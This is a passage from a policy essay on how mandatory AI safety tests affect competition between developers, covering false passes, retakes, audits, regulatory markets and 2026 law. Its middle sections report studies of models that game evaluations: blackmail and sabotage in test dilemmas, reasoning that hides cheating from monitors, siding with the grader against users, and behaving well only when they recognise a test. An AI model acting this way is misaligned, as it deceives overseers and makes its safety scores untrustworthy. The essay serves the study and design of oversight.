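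The leader should slow down if it expects its rival to do the same, even though it gives up its lead. A mandatory bar could provide that assurance, since the rival would have to stop at the threshold too. This would be good for both firms' profits and for safety, but it is the opposite of an alignment subsidy, because the leader ends up level with its rival.

That result partly reflects how Fudenberg and Koh treat safety. Their threshold is the same for both firms, and neither firm can raise it. If A's safety work let it build more capable systems than B without adding risk, a bar that measured each system separately would let A go further. That would give A an advantage even while both firms were pacing, at least until its safety methods spread.

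In this model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, whereas in the risk-compensation model it encourages a larger step. When the threshold moves quickly, a firm that paces itself can grow almost as fast as one that races, so it has less to gain by racing.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see each other's systems only when they are deployed, after a delay. A firm could then race in secret and build a lead before its rival noticed. If the delay were six months and the threshold moved at half of full speed, the lead would equal three months of full-speed development. When either racing or pacing is possible and the maximum risk is low enough, pacing lasts only if the delay is short. The researchers suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help by revealing progress earlier. A test that applies only before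 release would come too late. The danger may be greater than their calculation implies, since they assume that a system creates no risk until its firm deploys it.

### The number of competitors

With more than two developers, one firm's restraint does less to calm the race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely if one of them builds AGI.

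When more than a certain number of companies compete, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about the study, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

If a company makes a believable commitment to more safety and less speed, its competitors feel less pressure and slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. This is more hopeful than the result by Jensen and colleagues, in which helping a cautious developer could provoke its rival into taking more risks. The results probably differ because the commitment makes a company a slower competitor, while cheaper computing makes it a stronger one. A safety bar can force B to be more careful, which should calm the race, but it can also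 improve A's position, which may intensify it.

The bar could also reduce the number of developers, if some can't afford to comply. In this model that would make the race safer, although customers would have fewer products to choose from. A developer that falls behind but stays in the race doesn't bring the same safety benefit, because it still puts pressure on the others and now has to catch up.

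Taking money away from developers doesn't always make them safer, either. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources raise the risk of catastrophe when there are many companies, but lower it when there are few, because those few can do more safety work as well as move faster. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

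Testing fees and paperwork have the opposite effect of such support because they use up resources without making a system safer. When there are only a few leading developers, this is another reason for the government to pay for the tests.

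## Whether passing the test means the system is safer

A developer that can't avoid the test may still pass it without making its system safe. The law treats every pass alike, so each unsafe system that passes reduces what safer developers gain from the test.

### What false passes do to the market

A false pass is an unsafe system's success on a safety test. Suppose developers submit 100 systems, half of them safe, and safe systems pass 95% of the time. If unsafe systems pass 40% of the time, the regulator will on average approve 47.5 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones. About 70% of released systems are then safe. In general,

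*safe share of released systems = s × a ÷ (s × a + (1 − s) × f)*

where *s* is the share of submitted systems that are safe, *a* is the rate at which safe systems pass and *f* is the rate at which unsafe ones pass.

False passes also shrink the alignment subsidy. In the worked example, B must spend 30 to make its system safe. If B submits the unsafe system first and does the safety work only if that system fails, its expected cost is 30 times the chance of failing. A's expected gain falls by the same proportion, leaving aside the small chance that A's own system fails.

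| Unsafe systems that pass | Safe share of released systems | A's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 28.5 |
| 40% | 70% | 18 |
| 90% | 51% | 3 |
| 97% | 49% | 0.9 |

Without a test, half of the released systems would be safe. A test that 90% of unsafe systems pass barely raises that share, and one that 97% of them pass slightly lowers it. Unsafe systems could pass that often if their developers prepared for the test more carefully than everyone else.

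Retakes make false passes more common. If attempts are independent, an unsafe system with a 40% chance of passing each time has a 92% chance of passing within five attempts. Almost every safe system would also pass within five, so the safe share of released systems would fall from 70% to 52%. Real attempts would not be fully independent, but a regulator still has good reason to limit retakes or to make developers explain what they changed.

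When false passes are easy to get, the test rewards skill at passing. Suppose B can spend 5 on preparing its system for the test instead of 30 on making it safe. B's capability falls to 95, while A, which spent 20 on real safety work, stays at 80. The bar has cut B's lead by only 5. B also has an official pass, so A may lose its safety premium, and A now knows that it could have passed by spending much less than 20.

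### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

Some tests fail to pick out the safer system even when nobody games them. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether popular safety tests measured anything different from capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat language models on 12 capability tests in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to combine each model's 12 scores into the single number that best captured the differences between models. This number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores.

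The researchers ranked the models by this number and by their scores on each safety test, then calculated the correlation between the first ranking and each of the others. A correlation of 100% means more capable models always got safer scores, and −100% means they always got less safe ones.

| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| QuALITY: understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 89% |
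| ETHICS: recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench: giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to get around safeguards | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI: avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy: not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |
| WMDP: lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

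The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the top four safety tests in the table tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability test did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined were open to "safetywashing", where a developer presents an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

Small differences in test design greatly changed how scores correlated with capability. One test of social bias has questions about situations where the facts don't settle the answer, and its scores had a correlation of −37% with capability. A companion version adds the missing facts, which makes it a test of reading comprehension, and the correlation rises to 77%. Although the second version was clearly presented as a comparison for the first, Google DeepMind reported results from it as evidence of safety.

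If a regulator required systems to pass tests like the top four in the table, B's neglected but more capable system might pass while A's failed, and the requirement would then subsidise capability. A test of dangerous knowledge has the opposite problem, because the most capable systems would tend to fail it unless their developers had removed or blocked that knowledge.

The models in this research are now very old, so the correlations may have changed. In 2025, PropensityBench found a correlation of about 0.10, much lower than most of those in the table. This fits a distinction that Ren and colleagues tentatively drew between tests of what a model knows about ethics, whose scores tracked capability, and tests of how it tends to behave, whose scores did not. They warned against relying on the distinction without measuring each test's correlation with capability, because arguments about what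 a test ought to measure had often been wrong.

A regulator could correct for capability by estimating the normal safety score at each capability level and judging systems by how far above or below it they score. Suppose the normal score is 60 for a system as capable as A's and 75 for one as capable as B's. If A's system scores 70 and B's scores 78, A's is 10 points above normal and B's is only 3 above. The corrected score identifies the developer who is better at safety, whom the alignment subsidy is meant to help.

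The corrected score would be a poor pass mark on its own, though. If the whole industry neglected safety, the normal score would fall, and a dangerous system could still score above it. Some of B's advantage may also be real, since patients benefit if a model gives fewer wrong medical answers, even if it does so only because it is more capable. It seems better to use the corrected score to choose tests and compare developers, and to base the pass mark on how much risk is acceptable.

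Ren and colleagues preferred tests designed to leave out capability, because researchers had often ignored earlier corrections. They also recommended that anyone who publishes a new safety test should report its correlation with capability.

### Training for the test

A developer can also train its system on problems that resemble the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to do this. The tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases.

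The researchers generated many similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which an AI behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text.

A regulator who used these tests would have seen an almost perfect result. However, training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

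A better method was to train the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. None of these conversations showed the AI itself resisting temptation. Even so, the model did as well on the original tests as the most directly trained model, with about one twenty-eighth as much training text, and it did better on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about AIs behaving well, also improved its behaviour in situations unlike those in the training text, reducing the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

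These results partly support the subsidy argument. A developer who knew the better method could pass more cheaply than by training for the test, so skill at safety could lower the cost of complying. That skill included getting the method's details right. When the researchers left out a single step, in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's principles more closely, the rate of unethical choices rose from about 1% to 19%.

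However, the two kinds of training produced almost the same test score, so the score alone could not show which model was safer. A regulator would need a second set of tests that looked quite different from the first. If a system did well on the first set and badly on the second, its developer probably trained it for the first. The experiments also used mainly small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

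### Behaving well for the grader

Safety training can also hide a problem instead of removing it. Many models now reason in writing before they answer, and monitors can read this reasoning for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for cheating also applied to the written reasoning. Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's answers associated with cheating became 26% more common.

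During the run, the share of cheating that was not mentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the reasoning to catch cheating would have missed those cases. In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, the share stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the increase.

A model may also be able to control its written reasoning without such a penalty. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is exceptionally good at this. Nobody knew when Google released the model because the test for this ability did not exist yet, so a safety bar at the time could not have taken it into account.

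Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, offers a general explanation for this kind of result. Developers often train AI agents by rewarding them for completing tasks and penalising them when a monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. If the monitor is imperfect, breaking the rule pays whenever

*gain from breaking the rule > chance of getting caught × penalty*

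For example, if a shortcut is worth 10 and the penalty is 40, the agent gains on average from taking the shortcut as long as the monitor catches it less than 25% of the time. Further training can then make the agent better at avoiding the monitor. An agent that can tell safety training apart from ordinary training might also learn to follow the rules only during safety training. This argument is theoretical, but the same inequality applies to a developer deciding whether to submit an unsafe system to a regulator.

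Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, have measured something close to what Baum describes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models put the wishes of their grader, meaning whatever scores their behaviour, above those of their users or developers. They made two copies of a model and trained both on invented articles and textbooks. From these, one copy learned that graders reward a certain style of computer code while the model's users, or OpenAI's leaders, prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then calculated

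*grader gap = how often the first copy used the style − how often the second copy used it*

If the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with its users or developers instead would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's older o3 model from different stages of a single training run. The grader gap tended to grow as training continued, while the model's preferences between other parties changed less. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without that tool. Late in the run, whether the model kept its promise depended much more than earlier on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

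*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on this research, includes a simpler case. A user asked for an odd number, but stray text revealed that a grader was rewarding even ones. The model deliberately ignored the user and gave an even number. The researchers picked this example by hand, so it does not show how often this happens. The training run also left out safety training, so the released version of o3 may have behaved differently.

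If safety training doesn't remove this tendency, a model could pass a safety test whenever it works out what the testers want. Højmark and colleagues point out that a good score would then no longer distinguish aligned models from ones that will behave badly once nobody is grading them. More training against bad behaviour might not help, because it could teach the model more about what graders reward.

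### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them, but an AI model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it.

Recognising tests could greatly increase false passes. Suppose an unsafe model passes 40% of the time when it does not recognise the test and always behaves well enough to pass when it does. If it recognises half of all tests, its pass rate rises to 70%. If it recognises five out of six, the rate rises to 90%, and the test hardly selects for safety.

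Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models a mixture of test material and records of real use and asked them to tell the two apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. This shows that by 2025 models had much of the ability they would need to behave differently in tests, though not that they did so.

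In 2026, according to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. This figure can't be compared with the 2025 result, and a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it. Anthropic also reported that its later Fable 5 model increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its training environment for reward, and that this could affect its behavior.

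A model's written reasoning sometimes shows the effect directly. Apollo Research recorded a model that had been told not to use code for part of a task. The model first considered whether anyone would know if it did, then realised that the testers could see any code it ran and decided it had better follow the instruction. A tester who looked only at its behaviour would have seen only that it complied.

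The UK's AI Security Institute faced the same uncertainty in October 2026, when it replayed a test in which one of Anthropic's models had seriously misbehaved. Newer Claude models misbehaved less but also said more often that they were being tested, so their better results could come from better alignment, recognising the test, or both. Recognising the test does not seem to explain everything, though, because the original model misbehaved just as often when the institute told it that the person its actions would affect was real.

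Similar doubts apply to other good results. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging, but before giving the models credit, a regulator would want to know how often they recognised that they were being tested.

One way to check for cheating is to test whether a model has the abilities it would need to cheat. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), by Google DeepMind's alignment team, describes tests of how well a model understands its own situation and whether it can carry out a difficult plan without a monitor noticing. If a model can do neither, its good behaviour on a safety test is more believable. This reassurance will probably disappear as models become more capable, and a model could also hide these abilities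 during the tests.

### Testing what developers understand

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) that behavioural tests work better for capability than for alignment. Testers can check whether a model is able to do something dangerous by training it to try its best and seeing whether it succeeds. To find out whether it would choose to, they have to watch how it behaves, and a model hiding its aims would behave well. Hubinger therefore proposed testing whether developers understand their models, including what a model has learned and why. Developers could show this by any method they liked.

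To pass, a developer would then have to explain where its model's answers come from, as well as train it to give good ones. Like Turner's proposal to make developers predict their models' output, this would favour companies that had invested in understanding their models.

Nobody has an agreed way to measure this kind of understanding. Turner's prediction test is one attempt, but he doubted that developers could pass it even for a tiny model. Average accuracy could also be misleading, because a developer might correctly predict 999 responses out of 1,000 and miss the one where the model does something catastrophic.

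Another option is to give a copy of the model a hidden flaw and see whether the developer can find it. Højmark and colleagues checked their own method similarly. They trained three models to please either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified which one each model had been trained to please. It was less consistent on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. The grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points for one and moved far less for the other, though Redwood thought the second model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

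A regulator could set exercises like this today. But a deliberately planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training, and developers might become good at finding only the kinds of flaws that regulators tend to plant. An understanding test would also need a pass mark that is difficult but achievable, for the same reason that other tests do.

### Hidden and changing tests

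The most obvious response to training for the test is to keep the tests secret. Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse this in *Strategic Evaluation* as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Society cares about a large set of tasks, but the evaluator knows only some of them. The developer may know others, such as safety problems it has discovered privately.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tests, the developer does best by concentrating on them, so the evaluator may not get the system that is best for society. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed set solves this when the evaluator's knowledge is incomplete. If the evaluator instead picks one task at random and keeps it secret until the system is finished, the developer does best by doing well on every task that might come up, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. It may even prepare for problems the evaluator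 has never heard of, because it does not know what the evaluator knows.

This works well only if the developer's guesses resemble what matters to society. A single task also gives a very noisy result. The variance of the score falls roughly in proportion to the number of tasks, so a fair test needs many of them. But each task that the evaluator reveals tells the developer more about what to expect next time. The theoretical limit on how far the developer's priorities can drift from society's grows with

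*m ÷ (m + F)*

where *m* is the number of tasks that the developer has seen and *F* is the number that matter. If 400 tasks matter and each round reveals 4, this fraction reaches one half after 100 rounds. If each round reveals 40, it reaches one half after 10.

The evaluator can respond by continually looking for gaps in its tests and filling them. Truong and colleagues simulated this with tasks based on the results of 48 AI systems on a well-known knowledge test. When the evaluator never updated its tests, the developer's priorities drifted further from society's in each round. With updates, they drifted at first and then came back, and faster updates worked better. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and rarely changing them, which the researchers note many public tests do by default.

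For a safety bar, this suggests a large, secret and frequently updated set of tests, but new tests take time to build and check. A developer that fails will want to see the evidence, and a court may let it, which would reveal some of the tests. If the regulator runs its tests on the developer's servers, the developer might also be able to record them. Secrecy would stop the developer from preparing, but a model may still recognise a test it has never seen.

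### Audits and evidence from real use

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, explain why harm can continue even when the paperwork is good. In their model, a developer chooses how much evidence about its system to make available and how much effort to put into reducing harm. A business customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. If harm occurs, the regulator needs usable evidence to impose a penalty.

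The developer provides exactly as much evidence as the rules require, because providing more would cost money and make penalties more likely. Its effort to reduce harm is

*effort = (size of penalty ÷ cost of effort) × (exposure through its own evidence and customers' monitoring + exposure through independent audits)*

until there is no harm left to prevent. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance if the developer meets the visible requirement but does less to reduce harm than would be best for society.

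In their example, the chance of harm is 60% if the developer makes no effort. When changing suppliers is very expensive, customers gain little from discovering a problem, so they monitor the system less. The developer then makes only a modest effort, and the chance of harm falls to 37%. If switching is much cheaper, it falls to 27%, and if there are also strong independent audits, it falls to zero. The developer provides the same amount of evidence in all three cases, so a regulator who checked only whether it had met the evidence requirement would see no difference.

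The example isn't calibrated to real data and has only one developer. But it supports making audits independent of the developer, because in this model strong enough audits work however hard it is to switch. Burnat and Davidson add that audits can also become a ceremony, because auditors and developers may both benefit from looking rigorous. Audits help only if the auditors have real access, can publish what they find and can trigger credible penalties, and if the regulator has a reason to test well.

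Two of the other remedies rely on what happens after release. Developers could be required to report serious incidents to the regulator, or to pay for harm when it occurs, whether or not anyone has found fault with their paperwork. Evidence from real use has an important advantage over a test, because if a model that tries to behave well only when tested treated all of its ordinary work as a test, it would actually have to behave well. Incident reports can also show the regulator which problems its tests have missed.

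Suppose monitoring after release finds and removes half the unsafe systems that passed. In the original example, where the false-pass rate is 40%, the safe share of systems on the market would rise from 70% to 83%. Even at a false-pass rate of 90%, the share would rise from 51% to 68%. B would also lose the business it had won by wrongly passing the test, which would restore some of A's advantage.

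B would still keep what it had earned before the regulator acted, and customers who had built products around its system might be slow to leave. Monitoring also finds frequent, visible failures much more easily than rare ones. Some harms, such as help with a biological weapon, could be catastrophic the first time they happen. Evidence from real use may come too late for these, so the regulator has to rely much more on the tests it runs before release.

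## Where the bar applies and who enforces it

A safety test can change competition only among the companies that have to take it. For many AI products, one company trains a general-purpose model and others adapt it for uses such as tutoring or medical advice. A regulator can set the bar at either stage or both, and someone then has to check whether the companies meet it.

### Testing the model or the products built on it

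In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) treat this choice as a game. A general-purpose developer, G, builds a model and makes it somewhat safe. A specialist, D, then adapts the model and can make it safer. Safer products earn more, and the two companies agree beforehand how to split the revenue.

In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the companies choose, and the cost of safety work grows with the square of the amount:

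*G's profit = G's share of revenue − (safety that G adds)²*

*D's profit = D's share of revenue − (safety that D adds)²*

Suppose each unit of safety brings in 4 in revenue and the companies split it equally, so each receives 2 per unit no matter who adds it. Each company adds safety until any more would cost it more than it earns back, which happens at 1 unit. The finished product then has a safety of 2, and each company receives 4 in revenue and spends 1, for a profit of 3.

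The regulator now requires D's product to reach a safety of 1.8, which is below its current level of 2. G knows that D must reach 1.8 whatever G does. If G adds nothing, D has to do all the work itself, at a cost of 1.8² = 3.24. D's revenue is 3.6, so it still makes a profit of 0.36 and stays in business. G also receives 3.6 but spends nothing, so its profit rises from 3 to 3.6. G therefore adds nothing, and safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

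With these numbers, any floor on D between 1.5 and 2 backfires. If the floor is below 1.5, G earns more by doing its share of the work as before. If it is 2 or above, the product has to be at least as safe as it was without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on D alone always backfires in this version of the game if both companies receive part of the revenue. The range of harmful floors is wider when G's share of the revenue is larger.

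Other floors work better:

| Floor | G adds | D adds | Safety | G's profit | D's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 on D | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 on G | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 4 |
| 4 on D | 1.17 | 2.83 | 4 | 6.63 | 0 |
| 2 on G and 4 on D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A strict floor on D doubles the product's safety, but G does only enough to keep D in business, and D earns nothing. With suitable floors on both, safety also doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. A simple promise could not have achieved this, because once G had added its 2 units, D could have raised its profit from 4 to 5 by adding 1 unit instead of 2, leaving G with a profit of only 2. The law makes the promise believable, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

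The game has only one general-purpose developer, so it can't show which of two would gain from a bar. But its formulas suggest that a bar on specialists could help the safer one. Suppose specialist D can choose between A's model, which has 1 unit of safety, and B's, which has none. Without a bar, D earns 3 with A's model and 1 with B's, so it would pay up to 2 extra for A's. With a bar of 1.8, D still earns 3 with A's model but only 0.36 with B's, so it would pay up to 2.64 extra. Some of the alignment subsidy therefore reaches A through its customers, provided they can compare the two models and switch easily.

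In Tsoy's model of the supply chain, minimum safety levels never reduced total investment in safety. The difference probably comes from how the supplier gets paid. Tsoy's supplier charges a fee that reflects how much its safety training saves its customers, so it loses money if it trains less. G receives the same share of revenue whether it did the safety work or left it to D.

A floor can also backfire in a version of the model where companies choose performance as well as safety. In an example with three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe, and a second floor on G prevented this. A floor can backfire only when it is below the level of safety the market already provides. The market probably provides little safety against harms that fall mainly on outsiders, so even a modest floor is likely to be above that level. Regulators should worry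 more about backfiring when the failures are ones that customers notice and pay to avoid, such as invented legal advice.

### Who does the checking

A government agency may struggle to hire people who understand the newest models, or to update its methods as quickly as developers update their systems. In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" as a solution. The government would set the outcomes that AI companies must achieve and license private regulators, and every company would have to hire one to check that it achieves them. Competition between these regulators would, in theory, produce better ways to find unsafe systems.

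Private regulators might compete by being lenient or cheap. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies how a government could pay them to be careful. It adds regulators to the race model by Han and colleagues, in which unsafe developers move faster but risk a disaster. A careful regulator spends 1 unit more than a careless one and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main example. A careless regulator catches nobody. Companies can see which kind of regulator they face before they decide whether to be safe. A company that gets caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

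One option is a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company that a regulator catches. But if companies behave well whenever a careful regulator is watching, that regulator has nobody to catch and loses the 1 unit it spent. Even if every company were always unsafe, a careful regulator would expect to earn only 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, less than the 1 unit it spends. Regulators therefore learn to be careless, and companies stay unsafe.

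The other option is to pay every regulator 1.2 and take the money back if it turns out to have missed an unsafe company. A careful regulator deters unsafe behaviour and keeps the payment, for a net gain of 0.2. A careless one attracts unsafe behaviour, misses it and loses the payment. In the simulations, this scheme led many regulators to become careful and reduced unsafe development in the middle range of risk, where it otherwise spreads even though it leaves the companies worse off.

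Some regulators still grew complacent after companies had been safe for a while, and unsafe development then returned. Larger payments made regulators more careful but also slowed companies down when the risk was too low to justify it. But Bova and colleagues found that, when the government was unsure how large the risk was, private regulators paid this way balanced the problems of unsafe development and unnecessary delay much better than direct government regulation did.

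The scheme depends on the government discovering what a regulator has missed. This is realistic for an AI system that often deceives its customers, because some of them will complain. But if a regulator misses that a system will help with a biological weapon, the government may learn of the mistake only after an attack. The theoretical model also matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose. If they could choose, B in the worked example would have a strong reason to look for the most lenient regulator, and a false pass would remove most of A's gain.

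### Evaluations without consequences

Much outside testing of AI systems is currently voluntary for developers. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that this work, a flagship project of people worried about extinction from AI, has ended up helping the AI companies. Testers usually need the developer's permission to examine a model before release, and the developer can then publicize the testing even if it ignores the findings. If B can look responsible this way at almost no cost, A's safety premium shrinks even though B's system is no safer.

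In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht is more sympathetic to evaluations but worries that everyone will learn from them to ignore alarming results. When testers report that a model can scheme against its users and the company releases it anyway, either the release was reckless and the testers should have opposed it openly, or the finding concerned future models and the alarm was exaggerated. If nothing bad then happens, opponents of regulation can cite the case to dismiss the next warning. Leicht wrote this around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, when he knew of no jurisdiction that required new models to achieve particular evaluation results before release.

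He also sees incentives to run the wrong tests. Frightening results about what a model can do attract attention, and developers may welcome them as advertising for how powerful the model is. Results about how often a model misbehaves are harder to turn into headlines, but a safety bar needs them more. Leicht would like each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, from releasing the model without limits to not releasing it at all, though the testers would not have to be the ones who make it.

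Defenders of voluntary evaluations reply that these evaluations develop the experienced testers, tried methods and secure ways of giving outsiders access to a model that a mandatory test would need. If these already exist, legislators only have to make cooperation compulsory. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary otherwise critical of the company, offers some evidence for this. It notes that the idea of a company safety framework spread from Anthropic to its rivals and later became law in California and New York.

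However, those states mainly adopted a duty to have a framework and publish it. Voluntary evaluations seem to have made transparency laws easier to enact, but so far they have not led either state to require a passing result.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

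This is a required procedure, and the Commission can act against a model it considers too dangerous. Developers don't need an official examiner's approval before selling a model. The power to restrict sales may still matter more than the fines, because in the race model by Han and colleagues, delay deterred unsafe developers better than lost earnings did.

California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Because SB 53 lets each company write its own framework, it can penalise a company for promising more. If A promises a safety level of 90 and reaches 85, it has broken its framework, while B can promise 50, reach 55 and comply with a much less safe system. A common bar would hold both companies to the same safety level.

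State laws may not last. *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, describes a White House proposal to override state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies. The proposal was not yet law in July 2026.

At the federal level, the United States relies on cooperation. An executive order in June asked developers for about a month of access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In August the government and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models. They did not publish it, which made smaller AI companies unhappy, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. A month later, policy advocates asked President Trump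 to release the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Keeping the rules secret is different from keeping the test questions secret. A company that hasn't been told the rules doesn't know what level of safety it has to reach, so its compliance cost rises even if its system is very safe. The advantage then goes to companies with good access to the government, which may or may not be the safer ones.

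The newest commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
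2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the rest.

The accord creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it a formal version of industry self-regulation, with only a vague reference to future laws. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but said it was only "a start."

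Each company has since agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. There is no deadline for the auditors' work itself.

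Under these commitments, a company could hire an auditor on time, receive a damning report months later and still release its model. Each company also hires its own auditor, which keeps its fee even if it misses something. Bova and colleagues would expect careless checking under conditions close to these, though an auditor might still be careful to protect its reputation. Legislators could build on the accord by making the auditor's approval a condition of release.

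In the United States, such a condition would need an act of Congress. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) analyses "approval regulation," which requires a company to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Mark and Scher think courts would probably find this consistent with the constitutional protection of free speech, but that existing agencies lack the authority to impose it. They also warn that normal government procedures may be too slow for AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, June 2026) examines OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, which appeared in the same week as a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act. Both were still proposals at the time.

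### The companies' own frameworks

For now, the closest thing to a safety bar in the United States is the rules that companies write for themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, lists four kinds of dangerous capability or use. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third is an AI system with enough access and skill to carry out catastrophic sabotage, and the fourth is a system that can do the work of large teams of researchers. Protections become stricter as the danger grows. For the first weapons category, for example, Anthropic commits to keeping filters at least as robust as its original constitutional classifiers.

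For the most advanced systems, the policy recommends that all developers make "a strong argument" that their systems will not cause a catastrophe, but it sets no fixed test, and Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard on its own. Its firm commitments for these systems mostly concern procedure and disclosure. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the risks are acceptable. An outside expert must review a report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and omits important information, or if the trust that helps govern the company requests a review.

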